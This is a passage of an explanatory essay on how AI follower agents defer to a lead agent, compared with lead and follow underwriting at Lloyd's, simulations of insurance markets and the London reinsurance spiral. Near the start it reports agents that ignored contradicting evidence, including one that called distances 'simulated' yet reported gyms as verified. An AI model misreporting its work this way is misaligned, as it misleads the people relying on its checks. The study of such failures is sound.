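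In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), something contradicted the error before the run failed. In 60 of those 68 (88%), no agent acted on the evidence available to it. Agents never mentioned the evidence in 41 of these runs, and in the other 19 they acknowledged it but carried on. One agent assigned to verify the distances to some gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

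An agent, tool or verifier flagged a problem in 29 runs. The agent that had made the error or its coordinator did so in 17 of these, a tool or verifier in nine, and another agent in only three. Teams responded in 34 runs, including some where nothing had clearly flagged the problem. They usually retried or made a new plan. No response completely removed the error, and only four removed part of it.

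The coordinator of Magentic-One, a system with agents for browsing, reading files and programming, kept a progress log and could notice when the team was repeating itself. It then changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the repetition, so the team got stuck again in a different way. In the warehouse example, a coordinator might notice that its followers keep reaching conflicting prices and ask them to compare similar buildings again. If the shared summary still places the warehouse outside the flood zone, the new comparison will start from the same mistake.

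Restoring an earlier saved state wouldn't have solved most of these problems either. Wang and colleagues judged it would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the team would probably have repeated it.

In 10 of the 59 runs of CaptainAgent, a system whose manager assembles a team of experts, the manager garbled the task or replaced it with a different one before giving it to the experts. The experts never saw the original question, so they had little chance of noticing that they were answering the wrong one.

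These results don't show how often detection works, because the sample includes only failed runs. A team that noticed and removed an error would usually have succeeded, so its run would have been left out. Estimating how often detection helps would require examining successful runs too. Claude, an AI model, annotated the runs, and no human has checked its annotations yet. In 59% of the runs that could be compared, the origin Claude chose was within one step of the mistake that people had marked, although the two labels don't mean quite the same thing.

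### What a coordinator catches

The best-known figures in favour of a central agent come from Kim and colleagues' *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, which reports that teams amplify errors 17.2 times without coordination and 4.4 times with a coordinator. In the paper's current version, both figures measure extra computing work, not error rates.

The table compares this measure with how often each kind of team failed. The last column divides each team's average failure rate by that of a single agent. These ratios are close to 1, and most are below the range of 1.1 to 1.3 that Kim and colleagues quote.

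| Arrangement | Extra-work measure | Tasks completed | Failure rate relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Separate agents, no communication | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Agents that debate as equals | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Coordinator with workers | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |
| Coordinator, with workers also communicating | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |

Teams with a coordinator failed about 15% less often than teams of separate agents, but no less often than a single agent. The extra-work measure did not significantly predict performance by itself after Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the teams.

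The separate agents were also at a disadvantage because a program joined their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. The result therefore doesn't show that 20 followers who judge alone and then vote would do worse than followers with a coordinator.

Still, coordinators did catch errors. A coordinator reads several workers' outputs before combining them, so it can notice when two conflict or when one has left something out. Logical contradictions occurred in 9.1% of cases with a coordinator and 16.8% with separate agents. Omissions of earlier information occurred in 8.3% of cases with a coordinator and 24.1% with separate agents.

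The benefit of a coordinator depended on the task. In financial research, where agents could study filings, news and operations separately, teams with a coordinator completed 63% of tasks, compared with 35% for a single agent. Much of this gain came from dividing the work, since separate agents without a coordinator completed about 55%. In a planning game where each step depended on the one before, a coordinator reduced success from 57% to 28%.

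In this design, the coordinator checks its workers' answers, but no other agent checks the coordinator's final answer. Suppose each worker is wrong 30% of the time and the coordinator catches 70% of those mistakes. Only 9% of the workers' answers then reach the final stage with an undetected mistake. But if the coordinator then makes its own mistake in 20% of cases, checking the workers doesn't reduce that 20%. Kim and colleagues didn't measure the effect of the coordinator's own mistakes separately. Xie and colleagues did, by starting errors at the centre, and saw them spread to every agent.

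The order of work also matters. A coordinator that reads the workers' answers after they have judged alone can check them for errors. The lead in the running example gives its verdict first, so it can influence the answers that might have exposed its mistake. Many coordinators describe the task at the start and combine the results at the end, so they can both influence the workers and check their answers. Evidence that they catch errors at the end doesn't show that their opening message introduces none.

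One result suggests that a coordinator's ability may matter less than its position implies. Kim and colleagues tested teams on a web-research task, combining stronger and weaker models from the same company. For all three companies, teams with stronger workers and a weaker coordinator did slightly better than teams with the opposite arrangement. The differences were only two to five percentage points on 100 questions, so they could easily be due to chance. A weaker coordinator also differs from one that confidently gives its workers a false claim.

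## Deciding what followers may hand over to the lead

An operator can let followers rely on the lead for some tasks and require them to do others themselves. Insurers in London have long divided their work this way. In 1810 a broker, James Barnes, told a parliamentary committee that underwriters would join a policy once someone whose judgement they trusted had begun it. The Lloyd's Market Association's *Lead and Follow in the Lloyd's and London Market*, a 2026 report by the consultancy Oxbow Partners, includes his remark and describes how this division of labour works today.

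### How insurers share a policy

Lloyd's is a marketplace, not an insurance company. Its insurers are syndicates, which are pools of investors' capital run by firms called managing agents. When a risk is too large for one syndicate, several share it.

In *Follow Me*, Leonard (2022) describes how several insurers come to share a policy. The client's broker first agrees the cover and price with a specialist, the lead underwriter, and records them in a document called a slip. The broker then takes the slip to other insurers, who can each decline or accept a share of the policy, called a line, on the lead's terms. Leonard imagines one of these followers, who hears a brief description, reflects that the lead is "a solid man" and takes 5%.

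Suppose a lead insurer takes 20% of the policy on a warehouse and 20 followers take 4% each. Each insurer receives its share of the premium and pays the same share of every claim, so a £10 million fire claim costs the lead £2 million and each follower £400,000. If the lead set the price too low, all 21 insurers accepted that price, and the followers together bear 80% of the resulting loss.

Leads on ordinary shared policies generally don't charge their followers. They benefit instead from shaping the terms, being able to take larger lines and seeing more business from brokers.

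### What each task saves and what it gives up

Oxbow Partners interviewed 41 people in late 2025, mostly senior executives at insurers and brokers, and collected 60 survey responses. The first two columns of the table show how the Lloyd's Market Association report divides the work on an ordinary shared policy. The last two columns are inferences about what 20 followers save, and what scrutiny they lose, when they leave a task to the lead.

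| Task | Who does it now | Cost saved | Scrutiny lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing the cover and wording the policy | Lead | 20 separate drafts | A chance to notice a bad clause that binds everyone |
| Handling claims | Lead, with a second syndicate on complex claims | 20 reviews of each claim | A chance to notice an overpayment or a wrong refusal |
| Assessing the risk and setting the price | Lead, though many followers also do their own | Most of the experts' time | Separate judgments that could expose a wrong price |
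| Entering data and modelling catastrophes | Each insurer | Repeated work on the same file | A chance to notice misread data |
| Checking sanctions lists | Each insurer | Repeated searches for the same names | Little, if everyone searches the same list in the same way |
| Managing total exposure | Each insurer | Little | Knowledge of the follower's other policies |

Followers can easily leave the policy wording to the lead, since the insurers need a single text anyway. Judging a follower's total exposure is hard to hand over because the lead can't see it. A follower that already insures nine warehouses on the same river may not want a tenth, even at a good price. Pricing and risk assessment fall in between. A follower saves a lot of work by leaving both to the lead, but it gives up an assessment of its own that might have revealed the lead's mistake.

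Removing duplicate checks can make errors harder to catch. Insurers often authorize outside firms, called coverholders, to sell their policies, and each insurer then checks the same coverholder separately. Interviewees supported a plan for a third party to collect the information once, using a fixed set of questions. Any insurer could still ask more questions, but the Lloyd's Market Association notes that doing so might put it at a commercial disadvantage. Competition would therefore discourage insurers from looking for problems that the standard questions miss.

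Insurance claims at Lloyd's show how delegation can work with safeguards. Under Lloyd's (2023) guidance to managing agents, the lead syndicate decides a standard claim alone, and the others pay their shares. For a complex claim, a second syndicate must normally agree. A claim is complex if the client is likely to seek at least £2 million from Lloyd's syndicates for its own losses, or at least £1 million for liability to others. Legal disputes and regulatory investigations also make a claim complex, whatever its size. The two syndicates can drop the second review if it would add nothing.

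The lead must take reasonable care, act in the interests of all the syndicates and step aside if it has a conflict of interest. It must also tell followers how much money it recommends setting aside, and get their agreement before making a payment the policy doesn't require.

A follower that disagrees can request information and raise its concerns informally, but followers can demand a formal meeting only if they together hold at least half of the Lloyd's share. In the warehouse example, if all the insurers are Lloyd's syndicates, 13 of the 20 followers would have to join the request. A similar rule for AI agents would be risky, because followers that had copied the lead would have no reason to support one that had spotted a mistake.

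Survey respondents also thought claims handling was the task a lead was most likely to take on for followers. Many thought a lead was likely to take on underwriting and pricing too. Yet every interviewee rejected handing over risk assessment completely. The two results are compatible because the survey covered which tasks a lead could perform, not whether followers should stop checking its work.

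### Blind, silent and light-touch following

People in the London insurance market call a follower that accepts a lead's terms unchanged "silent" if it made its own assessment first and "blind" if it didn't. "Blind" is an insult, but the slip looks the same in both cases. Similarly, an AI follower's agreement doesn't show whether it copied the lead.

The difference matters when the lead is wrong. Suppose the lead accepts the price for the warehouse, and each of the 20 followers judges the price independently, with 70% accuracy, and joins only if it agrees. On average, if the price is too low, 14 followers decline and the broker fills 44% of the policy, including the lead's 20%. If the price is adequate, six decline and the broker fills 76%, so a poor response is a warning that the price may be too low.

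If the followers copy the lead on 80% of risks, the two figures become 89% and 95%, so the warning almost disappears. With blind followers, the policy always fills. (A real broker can approach more than 20 insurers, so the warning may take the form of a slow sale instead of an unfilled policy.)

Despite the rejection of blind following, followers that mainly supply capital may make far lighter checks if they trust the insurers at the top of the slip, according to the Lloyd's Market Association. This is a reasonable way to save money, because checks prevent fewer wrong decisions when the lead is more reliable. A check that catches 70% of mistakes prevents a wrong decision on 14% of risks if the lead is wrong 20% of the time, but on only 3.5% if the lead is wrong 5% of the time. The drawback is that the most trusted lead gets the least scrutiny, so more followers are likely to share any mistake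 it makes.

Most insurers also rely on reputation and informal market knowledge, rather than a systematic method, to decide which leads deserve this trust. Only a few combine these with data on a lead's past results and the kinds of business it writes, or try to separate the company's record from those of its individual underwriters.

Interviewees showed almost no support for Lloyd's accrediting leads. They feared accreditation would protect established firms and discourage innovation, and some asked what would happen to a lead's status if its team left mid-year. The same problem arises when an operator replaces the model behind a lead AI agent. The agent keeps its name and reputation, but its record may no longer predict its accuracy.

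A lead's position on the slip isn't a reliable guide either. Insurers in the survey reported leading an average of 43% of their business by premium, but Oxbow Partners judged that in much of it they led only technically and did little to shape the risk. A follower that checks only lightly behind such a lead may be relying on expertise the lead never applied.

The findings on how followers behave come from interviews, not from observing their decisions. Executives have a reason to condemn blind following in an interview, because their regulators condemn it. The report is therefore better evidence of what people in the market consider acceptable than of how often followers defer.

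### Accepting risks in advance

Some following insurers agree to share risks before they see them. The most formal arrangement is a consortium, in which several insurers authorize a lead to accept risks on their behalf. Each follower automatically takes a pre-agreed share of every risk the lead accepts (Lloyd's *Consortia* guidance), so the deference rate is 1 within the limits of the agreement.

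The lead of a consortium takes on nearly all the tasks in the table, including data entry, catastrophe modelling and sanctions checks. Followers still manage their own total exposure. They also have to use their judgment earlier, when they choose the lead and define which risks it may accept. Lloyd's advises them to consider making the lead refer some risks back to them, and to check whether the consortium's risks overlap with others they hold. A follower that joins a consortium without setting such limits cannot judge each risk later.

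Consortia led by underwriters grew from 3% of Lloyd's premium in 2017 to 7% in 2024, according to the Lloyd's Market Association. *Quarterly report* (Cameron, 2025) puts total premium in 2024 at £55.5 billion, so consortia accounted for about £3.9 billion.

Followers in a consortium pay the lead a fee that covers the cost of the work it does for them. Claims don't reduce this fee, so a lead that accepts a bad risk loses money on its own share but still earns fees on the followers' shares. The larger those shares are, the more the lead gains from accepting business it might otherwise have refused.

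A broker can also set up a facility, in which a group of insurers agrees to take a fixed percentage of many of the broker's risks. In October 2025, facilities covering several classes of insurance made up about 3% of Lloyd's premium and were growing fast. However, a broker could place good risks elsewhere and send the rest to the facility. Cameron reports that Lloyd's would not let certain facilities become a "dumping ground for inferior risks".

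AI followers that use a fixed rule for accepting the lead's judgments are vulnerable if another agent chooses which cases to send them. The lead may be much less accurate on those cases than it is overall, so an operator should measure its accuracy on the cases that the followers receive.

Software can also decide whether to join each risk as it arrives. Ki, a syndicate that Leonard describes as computer-controlled, expected to accept £1.2 billion of business as a follower in 2023. In Leonard's account, such a follower needs only a list of trusted leads and a target mix of risks, and doesn't have to understand the individual risk.

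Automated followers vary in how much they add to the lead's judgment. In *Differentiating algorithm underwriting from smart follow*, D'Souza, an engineer at Ki, distinguishes the company's "algorithmic underwriting" from vehicles that simply track successful insurers' business. D'Souza says Ki believes it can outperform the market. Software that accepted every risk offered by the same leads couldn't do this by choosing better risks, although it could have lower costs.

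Adoption of automatic following is uneven. In December 2024, the broker McGill and Partners launched Auton, the first fully digital facility at Lloyd's to follow lead underwriters automatically. The broker's head of digital solutions, Mark Gregson, told Insurance Times that most insurers couldn't yet use algorithmic underwriting.

Cheap automated following also affects the number of leads. Leading requires costly expertise, and insurers that only follow can save money by giving it up. In the survey, 42% of respondents expected fewer leads within two to three years, and 65% expected fewer within five to ten. Interviewees disagreed about how many the market needs. Some wanted 10 to 15 for each type of business, while several brokers thought three to five would usually be enough.

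The number of leads affects how far an error can spread, as well as competition. If 20 leads share a type of business equally, a mistaken belief held by one affects 5% of it. With four leads, it affects 25%. A smaller group could still make fewer mistakes if the best leads remain, but fewer followers would then have the expertise to notice a mistake or take over from a lead that failed.

### What supervisors expect of followers

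Supervisors have reason to be cautious. Intelligent Insurer's *Lloyd's admits delegated underwriting dragged loss ratios since 2013* (2026) reports that weak parts of Lloyd's delegated underwriting have long hurt its results, although the finding applies to coverholders as well as followers.

In Lloyd's *Delegated Underwriting Guidance*, managing agents remain responsible for the results of their underwriting, however much of it they automate. The guidance asks those that use automated following to:

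- define the rules, limits and assumptions behind each decision
- refer exceptions for manual review, and be able to override or pause the system
- keep a record of the data, rules and decisions
- watch for changes in performance, and set terms for ending the arrangement

Followers that join whole portfolios should also vet the lead, assess how much they depend on it, and repeat both checks regularly. These points are meant to guide judgment and are not binding.

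Lloyd's also warns of "dual delegation", in which a follower that uses another firm's software depends on both the lead's judgment and that firm's system. Vetting the lead more carefully wouldn't prevent errors in the software. Even if the lead assesses the warehouse correctly, the software may misread its location and accept a risk outside the follower's limits.

The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises insurers' financial soundness, expects delegated underwriting in London to grow. In *Insurance Supervision*, its directors Truran and Khan (2026) told insurers' chief executives to monitor these arrangements closely and consider how they would leave unprofitable ones. They had found that firms' reasons for delegating weren't always clear, and that a number of London insurers needed better data on their exposure. The second finding is a particular concern because managing exposure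 is the task that followers keep.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat customers, has taken a different approach to product governance, which includes ensuring that a product offers customers fair value. Under its *Simplifying the insurance rules* (2025), insurers that create a product together can make one lead solely responsible for this task. The others may rely on the lead but must give it the information it needs. *"Lead Manufacturers" for Insurance Products* (2026), by the law firm Keoghs, points out that the change doesn't affect how insurers delegate underwriting and claims.

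The lead also becomes liable for any compensation to customers, although it can ask the other insurers to reimburse it. The FCA decided that only an insurer or a Lloyd's managing agent could take this role. It had found that firms could show fair value less often when an intermediary had designed the product, and insurers have more capital to pay compensation.

Under the FCA's rule, the lead takes on responsibility along with the task, whereas at Lloyd's each follower remains responsible for its own underwriting. In both cases, a firm with money at stake is responsible for the result. An AI agent can't take on that responsibility, so an operator needs to decide which person or company is responsible for the lead's work and which for the followers' checks.

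### Where the comparison with AI agents holds and where it breaks

The division of labour also works well for AI agents. They too save the most by not repeating the lead's reading and reasoning, and may know things the lead doesn't. For example, an agent that manages a budget can leave a supplier's risk assessment to the lead but should still check whether the budget covers the contract.

Insurers stake their own capital, so a follower insuring 4% of a £100 million building has more reason to check the lead's work than one insuring 4% of a £1 million building. An AI follower loses nothing in either case, though its operator may bear the whole loss. The operator therefore has to tell followers when to check more carefully, for example by setting a money threshold like the one for complex claims.

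Insurers also differ more in what they know than AI followers do. They all get the same description of the risk from the same broker, but each has its own claims records and experience. AI followers often share a model as well as a file, so 20 of them can provide little more scrutiny than one independent judge. Less scrutiny is therefore lost when they hand a task to the lead than when insurers do, but only because they had less to offer.

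Finally, an insurer can refuse a risk, or express doubt by taking a smaller share of it. An AI follower that must answer "adequate" or "inadequate" can do neither. An operator could let each follower choose a share between 0% and 4%, even if no money changes hands, and treat a low total as a reason to review the lead's verdict. Like reporting probabilities, this would show how much each follower doubts the lead.

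Followers don't need to repeat all the lead's work to have grounds for refusing. Suppose the file on the warehouse is 50,000 tokens long. If the lead and all 20 followers read it, they process 1.05 million tokens. If only the lead reads it, and each follower reads a 2,000-token summary and the original 3,000-token flood report, the total is 150,000, or 86% less. The followers could then notice that the lead had misread the flood report, but they would miss an error in the fire survey unless it showed in the summary. The operator should therefore have the followers read whichever original document would do the most harm if the lead misread it.

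## Limiting the loss when all followers are wrong together

Suppose a lead underwriter prices 1,000 similar policies at £100 each, but claims will average £120 per policy. A follower with a 4% share of every policy collects £4,000 in premiums and can expect to pay £4,800 in claims, a loss of £800, or 20% of its premium. Every other insurer on the policies, including the lead, can also expect to lose 20% of its premium. The lead can expect to lose more money because it has a larger share.

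Sharing the policies reduces the effect of luck on each insurer but leaves the expected loss unchanged. Suppose each policy has a 1.2% chance of a £10,000 claim, but the lead assumed 1%. A follower that insures 40 of the policies alone collects £4,000 in premiums. It has a 62% chance of no claims and a £4,000 profit, and a 38% chance of losing at least £6,000. If it instead takes a 4% share of all 1,000 policies, it collects the same £4,000 but pays only £400 per claim. The standard deviation of its result falls from about £6,900 to £1,400, but it still loses £800 on average.

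Sharing also makes the insurers gain and lose together. They all make a profit in years with nine claims or fewer (about 24% of years) and a loss in years with 11 or more (about 65%).

The mistake shows up slowly in the claims. The lead expects ten claims a year and the true average is 12, but chance alone typically moves the yearly count by about three in either direction. It would take about 10,000 policies, or ten years of business, for the expected excess over the lead's estimate to reach two standard deviations.

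### Simulating a market of leads and followers

Lloyd's has long argued that sharing risks makes insurers' results less volatile and insolvency less likely. Olmez, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) tested this argument with a simulation in *Exploring the Dynamics of the Specialty Insurance Market*. They knew of no earlier quantitative academic test of it.

The market had five syndicates and 25 brokers and ran for 50 years. Each syndicate began with $10 million of capital. A policy produced one claim every ten years on average, and the average claim cost $3 million, so a fair annual price was $300,000. The syndicates didn't know this figure and estimated it from past claims, giving equal weight to their own claims and the industry average.

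Olmez and colleagues first ran the market without followers. Prices settled around $300,000 but varied considerably between syndicates, and at least one syndicate went bankrupt. They then let syndicates share each risk. The syndicate with the cheapest quote became the lead, with a standard line (share of the risk) of 50%, and followers had a standard line of 10%. Prices stayed close to $300,000, no syndicate became insolvent, and the syndicates' loss ratios (claims divided by premiums) moved closely together.

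Smaller lines probably explain much of the improvement. An average claim would cost a syndicate 30% of its starting capital if it insured the risk alone, but only 15% as the lead and 3% as a follower. Sharing also gave the five syndicates similar claims histories, so they calculated similar prices that did not independently confirm one another. This lack of independence did no harm in the simulation because the chance of a claim never changed, so the syndicates eventually learned the right price from past claims.

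The results support sharing risks, and Olmez and colleagues consider them a strong justification for the market's structure. But they provide little evidence about deference, because each follower calculated its own price and compared it with the lead's before choosing the size of its line. (The published rule gives a follower a larger line when its own price is higher than the lead's. That would reward underpricing, so it is presumably a mistake.) No follower copied the lead's assessment, so the simulation can't show what would happen if they all did.

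The run with followers also contained no catastrophes, which can produce claims on many policies at once. Olmez and colleagues left out reinsurance, did little to calibrate the model against real data and ran it only a limited number of times. They describe the loss ratios as tightly coupled but report no correlation.

In *Agent-based Modeling and Simulation of Ambiguity in Catastrophe Insurance Markets*, Bi, Zhao and colleagues (2025) simulated six insurers facing catastrophes over 50 years, and ran the simulation 100 times. Fewer insurers went bankrupt when followers shared each risk than when one insurer took it whole. In the market with followers, none went bankrupt when all the insurers used the most cautious setting for prices and capital. But the followers also calculated their own prices, so the simulation doesn't test what happens when followers copy the leader.

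The two simulations aren't fully independent. Zhe Feng, who works at the automated syndicate Ki, is an author of both, and the corresponding author of the first used a Ki address. Ki (2024) promotes to brokers its capacity as a follower, so the company has an interest in the market's structure.

### When insurers share a risk model

Insurers that rely on the same catastrophe model can also make the same mistake without a lead. *A simulation of the insurance industry* (Heinrich, Sabuco and Farmer, 2019) measured how sharing a model affects the number of firms that fail together.

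Each insurer and reinsurer in their simulation used one risk model to decide how much business it could safely accept. The researchers deliberately made each of the four models underestimate the risk in a different region and overestimate it in the other three. All four models were equally accurate overall.

Heinrich and colleagues compared markets in which firms used one, two, three or four of these models. They simulated each market 400 times, using the same catastrophes across all four markets. They also varied how much capital firms had to hold, setting it at either one or two times the loss each firm's model predicted for a once-in-200-years catastrophe. The table shows how often more than 10% of firms failed together.

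| Capital required | One model | Two models | Three models | Four models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the predicted loss | 22,486 | 16,137 | 12,419 | 10,323 |
| Twice the predicted loss | 4,212 | 3,013 | 1,981 | 1,561 |

With the higher capital requirement, using four models instead of one cut these large failures by 63%. The number of occasions on which firms failed hardly changed, so diversity mainly stopped them from failing at the same time. The worst events bankrupted more than a third of the firms when there was one model, while events that bankrupted more than 27% were rare when there were four.

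When all firms used one model, doubling the capital requirement cut large failures by 81%, compared with 54% for switching to four models without adding capital. Doing both cut them by 93%. However, a firm that must hold twice as much capital for each risk can insure only half as many risks with the same money.

The simulation probably overstates how much a second or third model would help in practice. By design, no two models underestimated the same region, but real models may share data and assumptions. AI models from different companies, for example, often make the same mistakes. Heinrich and colleagues describe their simulated market as entirely hypothetical, and the insurer MS Amlin funded the work.

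The simulation had no lead, but its results are relevant to followers that copy one. Firms that share a faulty model all lose money when its error comes to light, and so do followers that copy the same faulty assessment. A direct comparison would require simulating followers that copy several different leads.

Reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, had mixed effects. With four models and the higher capital requirement, there were 1,561 large failures with reinsurance and 1,229 without it. A reinsurer's failure can bring down insurers that were counting on it to pay, even if they used a different risk model. So firms can fail together because they depend on one another's money, as well as because they share a mistaken judgment.

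### The London reinsurance spiral

Both problems contributed to a crisis in London in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Reinsurers there sold excess-of-loss contracts, which pay the part of a loss above a set amount, up to a limit. They also bought these contracts from one another. *The London Market Excess of Loss Spiral* (Bell, 2014) explains that the contracts covered whole portfolios, so underwriters couldn't see when they were taking back risks they had already passed on.

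A simple example shows what happens next. Suppose reinsurers A and B each promise to pay the other's losses from a disaster above £10 million, up to a maximum payment of £100 million. A fire on an oil platform costs A £50 million:

1. A keeps £10 million of the loss and claims £40 million from B.
2. B keeps £10 million of that and claims £30 million from A.
3. A has already kept its £10 million, so it claims the whole £30 million from B, which claims it back from A.
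4. The claims continue until A has received the maximum £100 million from B. By then B has claimed £90 million from A.

The fire still costs the two reinsurers £50 million in total, but they have claimed £190 million from each other. B bears £10 million of this cost, as it planned. A bears the other £40 million, four times what it meant to keep, because it ran out of cover first.

The explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988 killed 167 men and caused an original insured loss of about $1.4 billion. Reinsurers then made 43,000 claims on one another, worth around $15 billion. The larger figure counts the same money many times, so it doesn't mean that the loss grew tenfold. The financial damage came from the loss ending up with the reinsurers that ran out of cover.

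At the time, the money behind Lloyd's syndicates came from individual investors, known as names, who had unlimited liability for their share of the losses. Their number grew from about 6,000 in 1970 to more than 34,000 in 1989. The new money increased the supply of reinsurance and pushed down its price. According to Bell, many underwriters accepted more of this business because they felt sure they could always pass the risk on.

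Six major disasters followed between October 1987 and January 1990, including Piper Alpha, the Exxon Valdez oil spill and Hurricane Hugo. Lloyd's lost £549 million on its 1988 business and £2.3 billion on its 1990 business. Its losses for 1988 to 1992 were about £8 billion, and the crisis bankrupted around 4,000 names. Lloyd's also faced large claims for asbestos and pollution under much older policies, so the spiral wasn't the only cause.

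Many names sued. In the best-known case, which concerned syndicates run by the Gooda Walker group, 3,095 names claimed £630 million (The Independent's *Law Report*, 1994). The defendants argued that the names had accepted unlimited liability and that nobody could have foreseen such a series of catastrophes.

Mr Justice Phillips ruled that the underwriters had been negligent because their exposure was "unintended, unplanned and unjustified by any proper analysis of risk". He didn't consider a large exposure negligent in itself. In his view, an underwriter in this business should plan how much exposure to accept and check that the syndicate keeps to the plan. The Gooda Walker underwriters had instead relied on past experience, although catastrophes don't follow a regular pattern.

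The names could recover only the losses this negligence caused. The judgment didn't set a total, but The Independent reported that their lawyers put it at £504 million.

### Shared misjudgment and circular exposure

Part of the damage came from a shared misjudgment. Bell reports that the market assumed there would be about five major catastrophes every 25 years. When six occurred in just over two years, many reinsurers turned out to have charged too little at once, like the insurers in the £100 policy example. A reinsurer that made its own assessment could have charged more or stayed out. Phillips noted that some underwriters had considered the special problems of this business, so a better judgment was possible at the time.

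Circular exposure was a separate problem. In the example, A can end up with four times its planned loss even if both reinsurers judge the chance of a fire correctly. A record of who reinsured whom would have helped A, but a second opinion on the platform's safety wouldn't have.

It is hard to say how much each problem cost, because the £8 billion includes both as well as the older asbestos and pollution claims. Bell attributes the spiral's growth mainly to new capital, competition and confidence in reinsurance, not to followers copying lead underwriters. The spiral is therefore good evidence that hidden connections are dangerous, but weaker evidence about deference.

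The two problems can reinforce each other. An underwriter who expects to pass a loss on has less reason to judge the risk carefully. Similarly, one AI agent might approve a payment because a second will review it, while the second approves it because it assumes the first has checked the invoice. The invoice then goes unchecked, even though neither agent copied a wrong judgment from the other.

The spiral also made mistakes very hard to correct. Years after the disasters, courts decided that reinsurers had wrongly added some claims together and that other claims should never have entered the spiral. By then, nobody could separate the valid amounts from the invalid ones. Settlement of the affected claims stopped for almost ten years.

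Equitas, which had taken over the old liabilities of Lloyd's syndicates, proposed using a statistical model to estimate the correct amounts. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the reinsurer R&Q objected that Equitas could recover nothing unless it proved the sums due contract by contract. In 2009 a court allowed the estimates. An operator whose agents build on one another's conclusions could face the same difficulty if it doesn't record which conclusions depend on which others.

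### What insurers' results could show

Simulations and a single crisis can't establish how much copying a lead costs insurers in normal years. Comparing insurers' results on the business they lead with their results on the business they follow could help, but the comparison is hard to interpret.

On an ordinary shared policy, the lead and its followers receive premiums and pay claims in the same proportions, so they have the same loss ratio, which is 120% in the £100 policy example. If an insurer's followed business does worse overall, it must have followed different policies from those it led, or taken larger lines on the bad ones. The difference doesn't show whether the insurer made its own assessment. Followers may also have lower costs, so they can make more profit than the lead on the same policy.

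A more informative comparison would separate policies the follower had assessed itself from those it had accepted on the lead's word. It would also include policies the follower had declined, since a good assessment may have helped it avoid bad ones. Insurers would need to have recorded these decisions at the time. Bell reports that Lloyd's could not give historical data on the performance of individual syndicates even to the official inquiry into the spiral, led by Sir David Walker in 1992.

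An operator of AI agents can collect this evidence more easily, by logging whether each follower made its own assessment and what it would have declined. Until operators do this, followers have to set limits without knowing exactly how much loss deference causes.

### Capping reliance on one lead

A follower can limit how much business it accepts from any one lead, however convincing that lead's assessments are. To set the cap, it needs to decide how much it could afford to lose and how wrong the lead might plausibly be:

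Most premium to accept from one lead = affordable loss / loss per £1 of premium if the lead is wrong

Suppose a follower can afford to lose £10,000 through one lead's mistake. If the lead's prices might be as wrong as in the £100 policy example, the follower could lose 20p per £1 of premium, so the cap is £50,000 of premium. If claims might exceed premiums by 50%, the cap is £20,000.

Using several leads makes a very large loss less likely but doesn't reduce the average loss. Suppose a follower collects £100,000 in total, and each lead has a 20% chance of having made this pricing mistake on all its business. If the follower relies on one lead, it has a 20% chance of losing £20,000. If it divides the business equally among five leads whose mistakes are independent, the chance of losing the full £20,000 falls to 1 in 3,125. The average loss is still £4,000, and the chance of losing something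 rises from 20% to 67%. A follower that could easily absorb a £20,000 loss therefore gains little from dividing its business among leads.

Most people surveyed for the Lloyd's Market Association expected the number of leads to fall, which would make a cap like this harder to meet.

Premium can also be a misleading measure of exposure. Lloyd's monitored syndicates by their premium income while the spiral was growing. The Walker inquiry criticized this because prices were falling quickly, so a syndicate could receive less premium while taking on much more risk. For rare, expensive events, capping the amount the follower might have to pay is safer.

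### Capping reliance on one assumption

Five leads provide much less protection if they all rely on the same flood map. Suppose errors in the map make all five leads misprice their business 10% of the time, and each lead's independent mistakes bring its total error rate to 20%. The chance that all five are wrong together is then about 10%, compared with 1 in 3,125 if all their errors were independent. With a single lead, the chance that all the business is mispriced would be 20%, so dividing it among five only halves that risk.

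A follower therefore also needs to cap the total business that depends on each important assumption, across all its leads. If four leads each provide £25,000 of business and three use the same catastrophe model, £75,000 depends on that model. The follower could be within its £50,000 cap for every lead and still have far too much at stake on one assumption. For AI followers, the AI model that a lead runs on should also count as a shared assumption.

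This cap can be hard to meet. Heinrich and colleagues cite surveys of insurers and reinsurers in Bermuda, where the share using only one company's catastrophe models rose from 39% in 2011 to 59% in 2017. That year, about 81% used the largest provider's models, alone or with another company's. A follower that wanted leads with unrelated models would have had few options.

The follower also has to know what each lead relied on. In the spiral, underwriters could not see which risks their contracts covered. A cautious follower can count business with unknown assumptions against every cap that might apply. This also gives leads a reason to disclose their assumptions, because followers can accept more business from leads that do.

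### Reserving for a joint error

A follower also needs money in reserve to cover the losses that the caps still allow. If it bases the amount on the lead's estimates, it will set aside too little exactly when the lead has underestimated the risk.

If the follower with a 4% line on 1,000 policies accepts the lead's claim rate of 1%, it can cover at least 99% of years by preparing for 18 claims. Those would cost it £7,200, so it needs £3,200 on top of its £4,000 premium. At the true rate of 1.2%, more than 18 claims occur in 3.7% of years, about five times as often as the follower expects. It would need £4,400 on top of the premium to cover at least 99% of years.

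The mistake also costs £800 in an average year, which would use up the £3,200 reserve in four years. A reserve gives the follower time to find the mistake, but the follower still has to look for it, because the wrong price might take ten years to show up in the claims.

The follower doesn't know the true rate, so it should work out how large a reserve it would need if the lead were wrong by a plausible amount. Competition can discourage this caution. Bi and colleagues point out that their most cautious setting wouldn't last in a competitive market, because other insurers would charge less and take the business. An operator that sets the rules for all its AI followers has more freedom to require a reserve, although it still has to supply the resources for one.

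The operator also needs to apply these limits to its followers as a group. An operator that owns all 20 followers bears the whole of a loss, unlike insurers on a shared policy, who each bear only their own part. In the underwriting example, a mistake that all 20 followers share costs £400,000, including £200,000 in extra loss for failing together. If the operator has £2 million in reserve, it should let the followers accept no more than five buildings based on the same unverified flood map, however many leads recommend them.

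## Choosing how many followers judge for themselves, and when

Caps and reserves limit the damage from a shared mistake. An operator can make such mistakes rarer by having some followers judge a case before they see the lead's verdict, combining all the verdicts and letting every follower adopt the result. The right number of followers depends on how much their judgments add to the lead's, the resources each judgment takes and how much is at stake.

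### Weighing the lead against independent followers

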